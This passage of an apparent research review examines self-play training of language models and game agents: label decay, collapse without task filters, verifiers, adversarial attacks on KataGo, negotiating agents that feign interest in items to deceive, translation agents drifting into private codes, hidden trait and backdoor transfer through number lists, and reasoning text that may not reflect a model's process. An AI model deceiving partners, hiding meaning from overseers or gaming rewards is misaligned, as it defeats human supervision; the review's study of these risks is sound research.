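| Model | Before training | R-Zero, untrained proposer | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| OctoThinker 3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| OctoThinker 8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 36.6 |

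R-Zero did better than Absolute Zero without any outside check, although it had the advantage of practising on mathematics while Absolute Zero practised on programs. The exact size of R-Zero's gains is uncertain because the figures in its paper disagree. For the 4B model, the gains are 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning according to the abstract, but 7.4 and 4.8 according to the tables.

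### Labels that get worse each round

Huang and colleagues also measured how often the majority answer was right by comparing it with answers from GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, from Gemini. They repeated the experiment with one shared model in both roles. All the figures below are for the 4B model, and the last four columns come from the separate analysis.

| Round | Labels correct, by GPT-4o (%) | Labels correct, by Gemini (%) | Mathematics score | Shared model, labels correct (%) | Shared model, mathematics score |
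|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | 46.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 |

The two judges differ by up to 14 points, and either may be wrong about a particular question, but both show a steady decline. This is partly because the proposer wrote harder questions, as intended. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's, so its votes were less reliable on the later questions.

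The shared model's labels were worse in every round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident when it answers its own questions, as one would expect if both roles have the same blind spots. But each version also wrote its own questions, so the difference in label quality may partly come from the questions.

With separate models, the mathematics score kept rising until more than half the labels were wrong, at least when judged against Gemini's answers. The rise may be partly due to the effect described above, in which a solver improves by settling on answers it already preferred. The score then fell in the fourth round but stayed above its starting point.

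Incorrect labels don't fully explain the fall. A 0.6B model began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving when 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect model collapse, the loss of variety or growth of bias that can occur when models train on model-written text.

Variety can disappear by chance when one model learns from another's output. Suppose a model uses a particular method in 1% of its solutions, and the next model learns by copying 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses the method. The next model may then never use it, in which case later models that learn only from their predecessor's output can't recover it. R-Zero's solver learns from rewards instead of copying everything, but a method it never tries can't earn a reward. The narrow range of questions that R-Diverse found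 in R-Zero fits this explanation, though Huang and colleagues did not test it directly.

R-Zero seems more useful as a first stage than as a loop to run indefinitely. The 4B model trained on human-labelled problems after R-Zero scored 2.35 points higher than a model trained on the human labels alone.

One result suggests that voting may not be the best way to use unchecked answers. *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* (2026) trains a model on several of its own solutions to a problem without treating any complete solution as correct. The idea is that a solution with the wrong final answer may still contain useful steps. On three years of the AIME mathematics competition, the average score rose from 19.1 to 45.5 for a 4B model and from 21.4 to 54.4 for an 8B model. These gains are much larger than R-Zero's, but the training signal still came from what the model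 could already write. The result also concerns a solver learning from its own attempts, so it doesn't show that a proposer and a solver would remain stable over many rounds.

### Removing the filter on tasks

R-Zero changes the questions and the labels at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what causes the decline. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Survive or Collapse*, asking whether the way a system scores answers or the choice of tasks it lets into training matters more.

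They used one model, Qwen3-4B, as both proposer and solver. The Python task was the same as the deduction tasks of Zhao and colleagues, in which the solver predicts a program's output. The experiment varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** It was either grounded in the output that the computer produced or based on the share of 16 attempts that agreed.
- **The proposer's reward.** This was 1 minus the solver's success rate. The reference answer was either the computer's output or the output that the proposer itself claimed.
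- **The data gate.** With the gate on, a program had to run and give the same output twice. With it off, anything in a readable format could enter training.

A proposer that supplies its own reference answers can easily cheat by supplying wrong ones. If it claims that a program prints 11 when the program prints 10, a good solver will appear to fail every time, and the proposer will earn the full reward.

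Pu and colleagues ran the same configurations on a simplified version of the Python task. Its language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, y)) gives 10 when x is 2 and y is 5. Every valid expression has exactly one answer, and the model had not seen the language before.

The table shows accuracy on validation questions. The model started at 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the twin.

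| Data gate | Proposer's reference answer | Solver's reward | Python task | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Computer | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Computer | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Computer | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Computer | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

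The model learned the Python task almost as well when rewarded for agreement as when rewarded for correct answers, provided the gate was on; with the gate off, it failed under every reward. Pu and colleagues found the same difference when they tested the models on finding inputs and writing code.

The failures had two causes. First, when the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, they converged on the same wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, the reward was close to its maximum while accuracy was close to zero. Second, bad tasks came to earn higher rewards than good ones, because agreement was easiest to reach on tasks without a clear answer.

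When the solver's reward was grounded, the trouble came from programs whose output can change between runs. For instance, a program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order each time, so a solver that understands the program perfectly can still predict the wrong order. As the proposer filled the training data with such programs, the correct answers stopped providing useful information.

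The twin's language can't express a program like that, and the two runs there with a grounded solver didn't collapse. This qualifies Pu and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of data matters more than the reward. A gate seems to matter because it ensures each question has one definite answer. If the task already guarantees this, a grounded reward can keep training stable without a gate.

The gains on the twin are also less certain than the losses. Its test has 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The gated runs, at 0.60 to 0.63, are therefore hard to distinguish from the ungated run that scored 0.58, but the fall to 0.18 is far too large to be chance.

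R-Zero improved for three rounds without running a program to check answers. It may have avoided a similar collapse partly because it stopped early, after 45 solver steps. It also drops questions on which nearly all the solver's answers agree, so the solver doesn't keep practising on those where it almost always gives the same wrong answer.

### How much can leak through?

Most real filters are neither perfect nor absent. Pu and colleagues therefore let a random share of the failed programs through the gate, in runs where neither role had a grounded reward. The effects appeared at different leak rates depending on the measurement:

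- At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between the agreement reward and the solver's true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Validation accuracy on the Python task hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668.
- At 0.20, validation accuracy was still 0.651. At 0.40 it was 0.004.
- An average over a wider mix of tests was 0.329 at a leak rate of 0.40, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It fell below the start only at 0.70, and then only from 0.316 to 0.305.

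The average therefore hid a complete failure on the task the model was practising. It would have looked poor beside the 0.619 reached by a run with a strict gate, but a team with only one run might have concluded that training was making little difference.

The growing gap in training was an earlier warning, but measuring it requires the true answers to the training tasks, which came from running the programs. A team with no outside check would see only the rising agreement reward.

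Waiting before loosening the gate didn't help. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 0.05. After 450 steps, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the run that stayed strict. This is odd, because a leak of 0.05 from the beginning had done almost no harm. Either the timing matters for reasons nobody has explained, or results vary a lot between runs.

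### A better proposer can make things worse

In the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the solver reached its wrong consensus sooner when the proposer's reward was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since one would expect a proposer with access to the right answers to slow the collapse.

Their explanation is that a grounded proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to converge, but that without a grounded reward nothing ensures the attempts converge on the right answer. The same pair of rewards worked well with the gate on.

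The evidence for the paradox is thin because it compares the speed of two runs that both ended near zero. On the twin, the run with the grounded proposer finished at 0.38 and the run without it at 0.18, so the better-informed proposer was associated with less damage by the end.

### What the gate doesn't solve

A strict gate prevented collapse, but accuracy still plateaued. In the fully grounded run, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly as the solver practised on old ones. It stopped rising at about step 440. Late in the strict run without grounded rewards, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered training. Most failed because their difficulty no longer suited the solver, so letting in broken programs didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

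The gate is an outside check, because even in the run where neither reward was grounded, a computer had run every program twice before the solver saw it. The solver didn't receive the correct output, but it practised only on questions that had one. The experiment shows that checking the tasks can sometimes make up for not checking the answers, but not that a loop can work without either check. A question about history or the quality of an essay may have no program to run.

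The study also covers only one 4B model and short, artificial tasks. A larger model might write fewer broken programs without a gate, or it might reach a false consensus more quickly.

### Why random mistakes do less harm

A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful if the mistakes aren't systematic. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8B model on 374 fixed programming problems and randomly reversed passes and failures in the test results. In their main experiment, each reversal applied to every attempt at a problem.

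Without noise, the model averaged 0.890 on 90 validation problems. The average stayed within one point of this when 20% of the groups had reversed results, and within about two points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The average fell sharply at 40% noise and above.

The reason is that reversing a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

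(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2 this is 0.6A, so the update is smaller but on average still points in the right direction. At p = 0.5 it is zero. GRPO also limits the size of each update, which complicates the calculation.

A wrong majority vote is a much worse kind of error. In the example with twelve wrong answers and four right ones, voting reverses the reward for the whole group, and will do so again whenever the question reappears. For that question p is effectively 1, and the average advantage is −A. Redrawing the votes doesn't cancel the error, because it comes from the solver's preference for the wrong answer.

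Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, which they note doesn't represent a verifier with lasting blind spots. Their trials with language models as judges come closer to that case. When a 30B model predicted whether each test would pass, the trained solver's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 using real tests. With a 4B judge, it was 0.704. These were single runs, and the judges may differ in the pattern as well as the number of their mistakes.

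That study also used a fixed set of problems. In self-play, a bad task can change what the proposer writes next, so one error can lead to more. This may be why Pu and colleagues saw damage at fairly low leak rates, although the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. A leak rate of 0.05 means that 5% of broken programs get in, not that 5% of the labels are wrong.

### Keeping an outside anchor

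The most reliable outside check is a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust against a formal specification. The specification states mathematically which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. Unit tests try only a few inputs, but a program that Verus accepts meets its specification for every permitted input.

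Verus can reject a correct program if it can't complete the proof, so Wilf and colleagues train the solver only on accepted programs and don't penalise the rest. They keep the proposer's weights fixed and give it earlier specifications with labels such as "easy" or "hard", based on the solver's latest results. The proposer then writes a new specification at a chosen difficulty.

Training for a 3B model started from 274 problems from human-written code, and the model was tested on two other sets of problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

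| Test | Prompting without training | Training on the starting problems only | Propose, Solve, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |

New problems clearly added something beyond the original ones. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 9.6 times, comes from a different set-up that started from the test problems themselves, without their solutions. In that set-up, self-play reached 36.8% on MBPP, while training without new problems reached only 3.8%. The ratio looks especially large because 3.8% is worse than the score with no training at all.

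The guarantee covers only the requirements in the specification. If a proposer asks for a function whose output is in order but doesn't require the output to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The solver then learns an answer that meets the specification but doesn't sort the list.

For tasks other than coding, documents can provide an outside check. *SPICE* (2025), by Liu, Jin and colleagues, uses a large collection of documents to create varied reasoning tasks with answers based on those documents. *Search Self-Play* (2026), by Lu, Wen and colleagues, extends self-play to retrieval, in which a model has to find information. A document contains information that didn't come from the pair, but it is weaker evidence than a proof because it may be wrong or the proposer may misread it.

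The outside reference can also come from people. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the proposer a few human-written examples and adds human-written problems to the solver's training. *SynCo* (2026) trains both agents on tasks that have already passed verification.

### Who scored the gains without a verifier?

Open-ended research has neither a proof checker nor a single right answer. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, nevertheless report that a model can improve at it by judging its own work. One 27B model, Qwen3.6, plays every role:

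1. The model attempts a research task by following a written workflow, which divides the work among several copies of the model.
2. It compares the result with the best one so far, then revises the workflow. This repeats several times.
3. It carries out the best workflow 18 times, compares the results in pairs and ranks them.
4. It trains on the records of the top 15 attempts, with the workflow removed from the original prompt.

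An outside model, GPT-5.5, wrote the tasks, but training used no outside judgement of the results. Lee and colleagues report that, after two cycles on eight tasks, the new model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per word-piece of output on four research benchmarks, and that its work beat the original's in 69.9% of comparisons on three research tasks it hadn't trained on.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made those comparisons, and language models also scored two of the public benchmarks. Programs scored the other four.

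| Benchmark | Scored by | Before | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench (out of 10) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (share of checklist) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| ScienceAgentBench (%) | Program | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| DSBench (0 to 1) | Program | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | Program | 37.5 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
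| SWE-bench Verified (%) | Program | 62.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

Relative to the starting scores, the two largest gains were on benchmarks that language models scored. Of the results that programs scored, two rose slightly and two fell slightly. The last two benchmarks test general computer work and software repair, not research, so gains there were less likely. But the changes on the program-scored research benchmarks were also small, similar in size to the variation between trials.

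The large gain on MLR-Bench came from finishing more papers. The original model delivered 31 papers in 60 attempts and the final model delivered 50, and each missing paper scored zero. The average score of delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88. On AstaBench, the number of delivered reports also rose, from 60 to 91 out of 120, while their average score fell. The extra papers may have been on harder tasks, so these averages don't prove that quality fell, but they do show that the gains didn't come from higher scores on delivered papers. Finishing more papers is a real improvement, but a much simpler one than doing better research.

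Score per word-piece can also overstate a model's improvement, because the model can raise it by writing less. On DSBench, the score rose by only 2%, so nearly all of the reported efficiency gain came from shorter output.

The comparisons on unseen tasks need similar care. After the first cycle, the new model won 53.9% overall, but 68% on the robotics task and fewer than half on the other two. Each pair of results received six judgements, from two models with three random seeds each, so the number of judgements overstates the amount of evidence.

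After training, the model delegated work to copies of itself without being told to in 87 of 110 runs on the private tasks, compared with one run before training. But the original model could already do this when asked. When both models were told to organise a team, the first-cycle model's share of wins over the original fell from 62.4% to 53.5%. None of the models delegated work in MLR-Bench, so teamwork can't explain the gain there.

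Lee and colleagues also found that the model's verdicts agreed with those of the outside judges 73% of the time before training and 93% after two cycles. This suggests that its judgement improved, or at least moved closer to that of stronger models. But if all the judges share a preference, perhaps for reports that look complete, their agreement would rise without the research getting better. No human expert scored the work. Lee and colleagues say their results don't establish a consistent gain across research tasks. When they compared the original and final models on each of the 12 MLR-Bench tasks, the p-value was 0.23, so chance alone could easily produce a difference as consistent as the one they saw.

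## Why can the results be hard for people to verify?

A computer or an expert can often confirm that one answer is right, but that doesn't show how the agent reached it or how the agent will behave on untested inputs. For example, KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human player, lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Two agents can also develop private meanings for words, and a model can pick up a preference from another model's output even when that output is only lists of numbers.

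### Answers, methods and untried inputs

The earlier example program, which removes duplicates and adds the two largest remaining numbers, returns 10 for 3, 7, 7, 2. A solver that adds the first two numbers also answers 10, and on 5, 1, 5 both methods give 6. The solver's error shows only on other lists, such as 9, 9, 4, where the right answer is 13 and the solver's method gives 18.

People therefore need to check the answer, the method and the behaviour on other inputs separately. In this example, two correct answers did not reveal that the method was wrong. Understanding the method doesn't always tell people how it will behave on other inputs, either. Someone could read the original program, approve of it and never notice that the list 7, 7 leaves it only one number to add. A neural network is much harder to read than a short program.

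More tests help, as long as future inputs resemble the tested ones. If an agent fails on one input in 1,000, the chance that it passes 3,000 random tests is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Passing 3,000 random tests in a row is fairly good evidence that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs, but only if later inputs come from the same source as the tests. An opponent can choose inputs that random testing would almost never produce.

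Even a strict check on a single answer doesn't show that the question was the right one. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, an agent can prove it at once by splitting each even number in half, and Lean will accept the proof. A mathematician would notice this omission, but a mistake in one of many definitions is harder to see, and a proposer can write thousands of statements, far more than people have time to read.

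### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero trained only against itself, so nobody taught it the ideas behind its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

They started inside the network. For each position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared positions on the line of play that AlphaZero chose, z⁺, with positions on lines that its search rejected, z⁻. They then looked for a list of multipliers, v, that gave the chosen line the higher score at each step:

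v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻.

Suppose a layer produced only three numbers, (4, 2, 7) on the chosen line and (4, 1, 9) on the rejected one. Setting v to (0, 1, 0) gives the chosen line a score of 2 and the rejected line a score of 1, so the second number might represent an idea that guided the choice. For plans that prevent something, the chosen line should have the lower score. The method favours a v with few non-zero entries, to keep irrelevant information out of the concept.

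Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a candidate, then checked whether it chose the same moves as the final version in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they kept a candidate only if they could consistently describe it better with AlphaZero's games than with human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

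The grandmasters first looked for the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
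| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The four players together found 13 of 52 moves before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. All four improved, though the fourth player solved only one more puzzle. The puzzles varied in difficulty, so an easier second set could explain some of the improvement. On the other hand, the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong.

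In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so in one line White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, but found it in two of four new puzzles afterwards.

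Another lesson, on gaining space on the board even if it meant giving up a pawn, failed. Before the lesson, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move in one of these puzzles but missed a quiet queen move that belonged to the plan. Anyone who had checked only the first move would have thought that the player and AlphaZero were following the same plan. In a new puzzle after the lesson, the same player considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it.

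The study is good evidence that people can learn some of what a self-taught system has discovered. It doesn't show how much they could learn, because the filters selected ideas that another network could pick up from examples, and the pupils were among the best players in the world. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, whose strength in chess is easy to establish from its results. In a field without clear wins and losses, people would first have to find out whether an unfamiliar strategy was good.

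### KataGo's hidden weakness

KataGo learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, and anyone can download it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's weights stayed fixed and hidden from the attacker, which learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, the attacker could query KataGo's network for the likely reply. It practised first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones that searched further ahead.

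The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own training. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against this protected version, and it found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72%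 of 50 games.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones, so its estimates gave little warning of the loss.

Human amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This cycle does not fit well with the spinning-top account, in which cycles become rare among very strong players. Sampling ordinary players of different strengths would not reveal the cycle unless the sample happened to include a similar attacker.

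The weakness in KataGo was hard to find, but people could understand it once it had been found. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. Training the attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or six years on a single graphics processor. A Go expert on the team then studied the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In the chess study, by contrast, even experts who had seen the right move could struggle to understand it.

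### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions with these rings, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 version, still using a ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design originally developed for image recognition, and trained it from scratch by self-play.

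| Defender | Attacker | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
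| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse during 2023. The "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones, expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating a position then blocks the recapture.

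The nine-round version learned to beat the earlier attackers more than 95% of the time. Its remaining losses came largely from new variants of the ring attack. People see these variants as nearly the same trick and can defend against all of them, but KataGo did not learn an equally general defence from the training.

The repairs still made attacks more difficult. The separately trained attacker won 81% of its games when the nine-round version used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if researchers can find attacks using less computing.

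The vision transformer's failure suggests that KataGo's network design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because an opponent with the same judgement has little reason to build a position that both sides misjudge. If neither copy recognises that the ring is in danger, neither will try to capture it, and playing more games won't correct the mistake. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate self-play as the cause.

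The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Later networks may be more robust, but beating all the old attackers would not establish that. Someone would have to train new attackers against the later network, and if those attackers failed, that would show only that this particular search found no weakness.

### Did Facebook's agents invent a secret language?

Agents that communicate in words seem easier to check than a Go network because people can read their messages, but this works only if the words keep their usual meaning. According to a popular story, Facebook shut down two negotiating agents in alarm because they had invented a secret language.

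Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had two agents divide a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points. The agents exchanged messages, and then each stated the deal. If their statements differed, both scored zero. Otherwise, each scored the value of the items it received.

The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward them for their scores. When both agents were updated, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers trained only one and kept the other fixed. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The work didn't end in an emergency shutdown, and people went on to negotiate with the trained agents in English. Few seemed to realise they were talking to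 a machine.

The divergence is unsurprising, because the score depended on the final deal and good English mattered only as far as it helped to reach one. If both agents learn that repeating "ball" three times means "I want all three balls", the phrase works, and the reward gives them no reason to go back to normal English.

An agent whose language stays readable can still learn tactics that work poorly on people. The strongest agent, which also simulated how the conversation might continue, averaged 8.3 points to 4.2 against the agent that only imitated people. Against real people, it averaged 4.6 to 4.2 and reached a deal in 57% of negotiations, compared with 76% for the imitating agent. It often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked on its practice partner, but some people chose to walk away with nothing instead of agreeing.

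Readable messages could also mislead. In one negotiation, the agent asked for four books and two hats, although the books were worth nothing to it. It then conceded the books and kept the hats, which gave it all 10 points. Lewis and colleagues found many cases of this tactic, which nobody had programmed.

### "Punk" means "child"

The negotiation paper mentions the drift only briefly, but Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured it with two translation agents in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. The first agent translated French sentences into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. During joint training, the first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, so the first could earn a high reward even if its English was wrong.

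Lee and colleagues measured both translations with BLEU scores. The last two rows of the table show results from training with added rewards meant to limit the drift. In both, a language model trained on image captions scores how natural the English is. In the last row, another model also scores how well the English matches a picture of the scene.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
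| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for natural English | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, with rewards for natural English and a matching picture | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Joint training raised the German score by 8.2 points while the English score fell by more than half. Someone who measured only the final translation would have seen steady progress. Training the second agent alone produced about three quarters of that gain without any drift.

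One trained pair of agents learned to use "punk" for "child", a code like the one in the earlier hypothetical example of two translators that swap "cat" and "dog". In the 35 development sentences whose human translation contained "child", the first agent wrote "punk" 15 times. No training text connected the two words. The second agent still translated "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" into correct German about a child sitting on a rock.

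A person who has the original French can easily see that "punk" is wrong. Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning are harder to catch. Lee and colleagues give the example "democracy is a political system", which could in principle stand for two elephants and a lion. This sentence would score well under a reward for natural English, so they added the pictures.

The picture reward seems to help, although the evidence is modest. It raised the English score by 1.2 points, while the scores without it had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points across three runs. The improvement appeared with every language model the researchers tried, and they saw no swaps like "punk" in the version with pictures. The extra rewards also improved the German, so the clearer English did not make performance on the task worse. However, these were small translation models from 2019, and the drift may be much larger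 or smaller in a modern language model.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A message can carry more than its meaning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats their procedure with two small language models:

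1. A model receives the instruction "You love cats" and becomes the teacher.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out any visible reference to the trait.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of these continuations. This is the student.
4. The student answers 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", and the researchers count how often it expresses the trait.

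Reading the data is unlikely to reveal the trait. Suppose the original model would continue a sequence with 3 or 7 equally often, and the instruction about cats raises the teacher's chance of writing 7 to 52%. Nobody would notice this in one sequence. But over 10,000 similar choices, the teacher would write 7 about 5,200 times instead of 5,000. Chance alone usually moves that count by only about 50, so the difference is large enough for training to pick up.

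These figures are invented, but the effect does seem to depend on small differences like these. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier findings that the trait passes mostly through a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would write different words or numbers. When researchers excluded these positions from training, most of the transfer disappeared.

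The same paper summarises a possible mechanism. Telling the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. As the student learns to predict the numbers the teacher generates, it learns a similar vector, which also affects what it says about animals. This would explain why transfer works best when teacher and student start from the same model. In a different model, the change that best reproduces the teacher's output may have nothing to do with cats.

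The two models do not always need to share a starting point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent between copies of one model, but that recent work has also found transfer between different models when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects.

Testing the student only for the teacher's trait may also miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on data from a teacher with one trait changed the probability of answers that express other traits. Students sometimes developed a preference that was similar but not identical to the teacher's. For example, someone who tests only for a love of cats might overlook a new preference for another animal. The changes were broad early in training and became more specific later.

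Favourite animals are harmless, but researchers have also reported the transfer of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Many of the preference results don't show exactly what the student learns. If a teacher prefers owls and the student names owls more often after training, the student may have acquired the preference or may just be more likely to mention owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* makes this objection to earlier studies. Its researchers also identified acquired traits from changes in the student's weights, without seeing the training data, so a trait that is invisible in the data may still be detectable in the model.

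The conditions for subliminal learning are common in mutual training. R-Zero, for example, starts its proposer and solver as copies of one model. A filter that checks whether questions are well formed would not remove a faint statistical pattern. But in the experiments described here, a student imitates a fixed teacher. A proposer and solver that learn from rewards may pass on traits more weakly or not at all, and these results don't show whether a trait would grow as it passed back and forth.

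### Absolute Zero's "uh-oh moment"

People sometimes cite Absolute Zero as an example of self-play itself producing a worrying attitude. Zhao and colleagues report that their version based on Llama 3.1 8B "occasionally" wrote concerning passages in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They call this the "uh-oh moment", print an example and recommend more work on safety during training.

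The paper does not report how often such passages appeared, or compare the model with the same Llama model before self-play or after training on human-written problems. The passages may have come from the self-play, from text Llama had already learned, or from reinforcement learning in general. They are a reason to investigate, but not evidence that the model had a lasting goal or would act on one.

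The case does show that the Python check doesn't assess the model's reasoning. A correct answer in the right format earns the full reward, even if the reasoning includes a concerning passage or a flawed argument that happens to reach the right answer. More generally, people can't rely on reasoning text to supervise a model if the text stops reflecting how the model reaches its answers.

### Which problems come from training in pairs?

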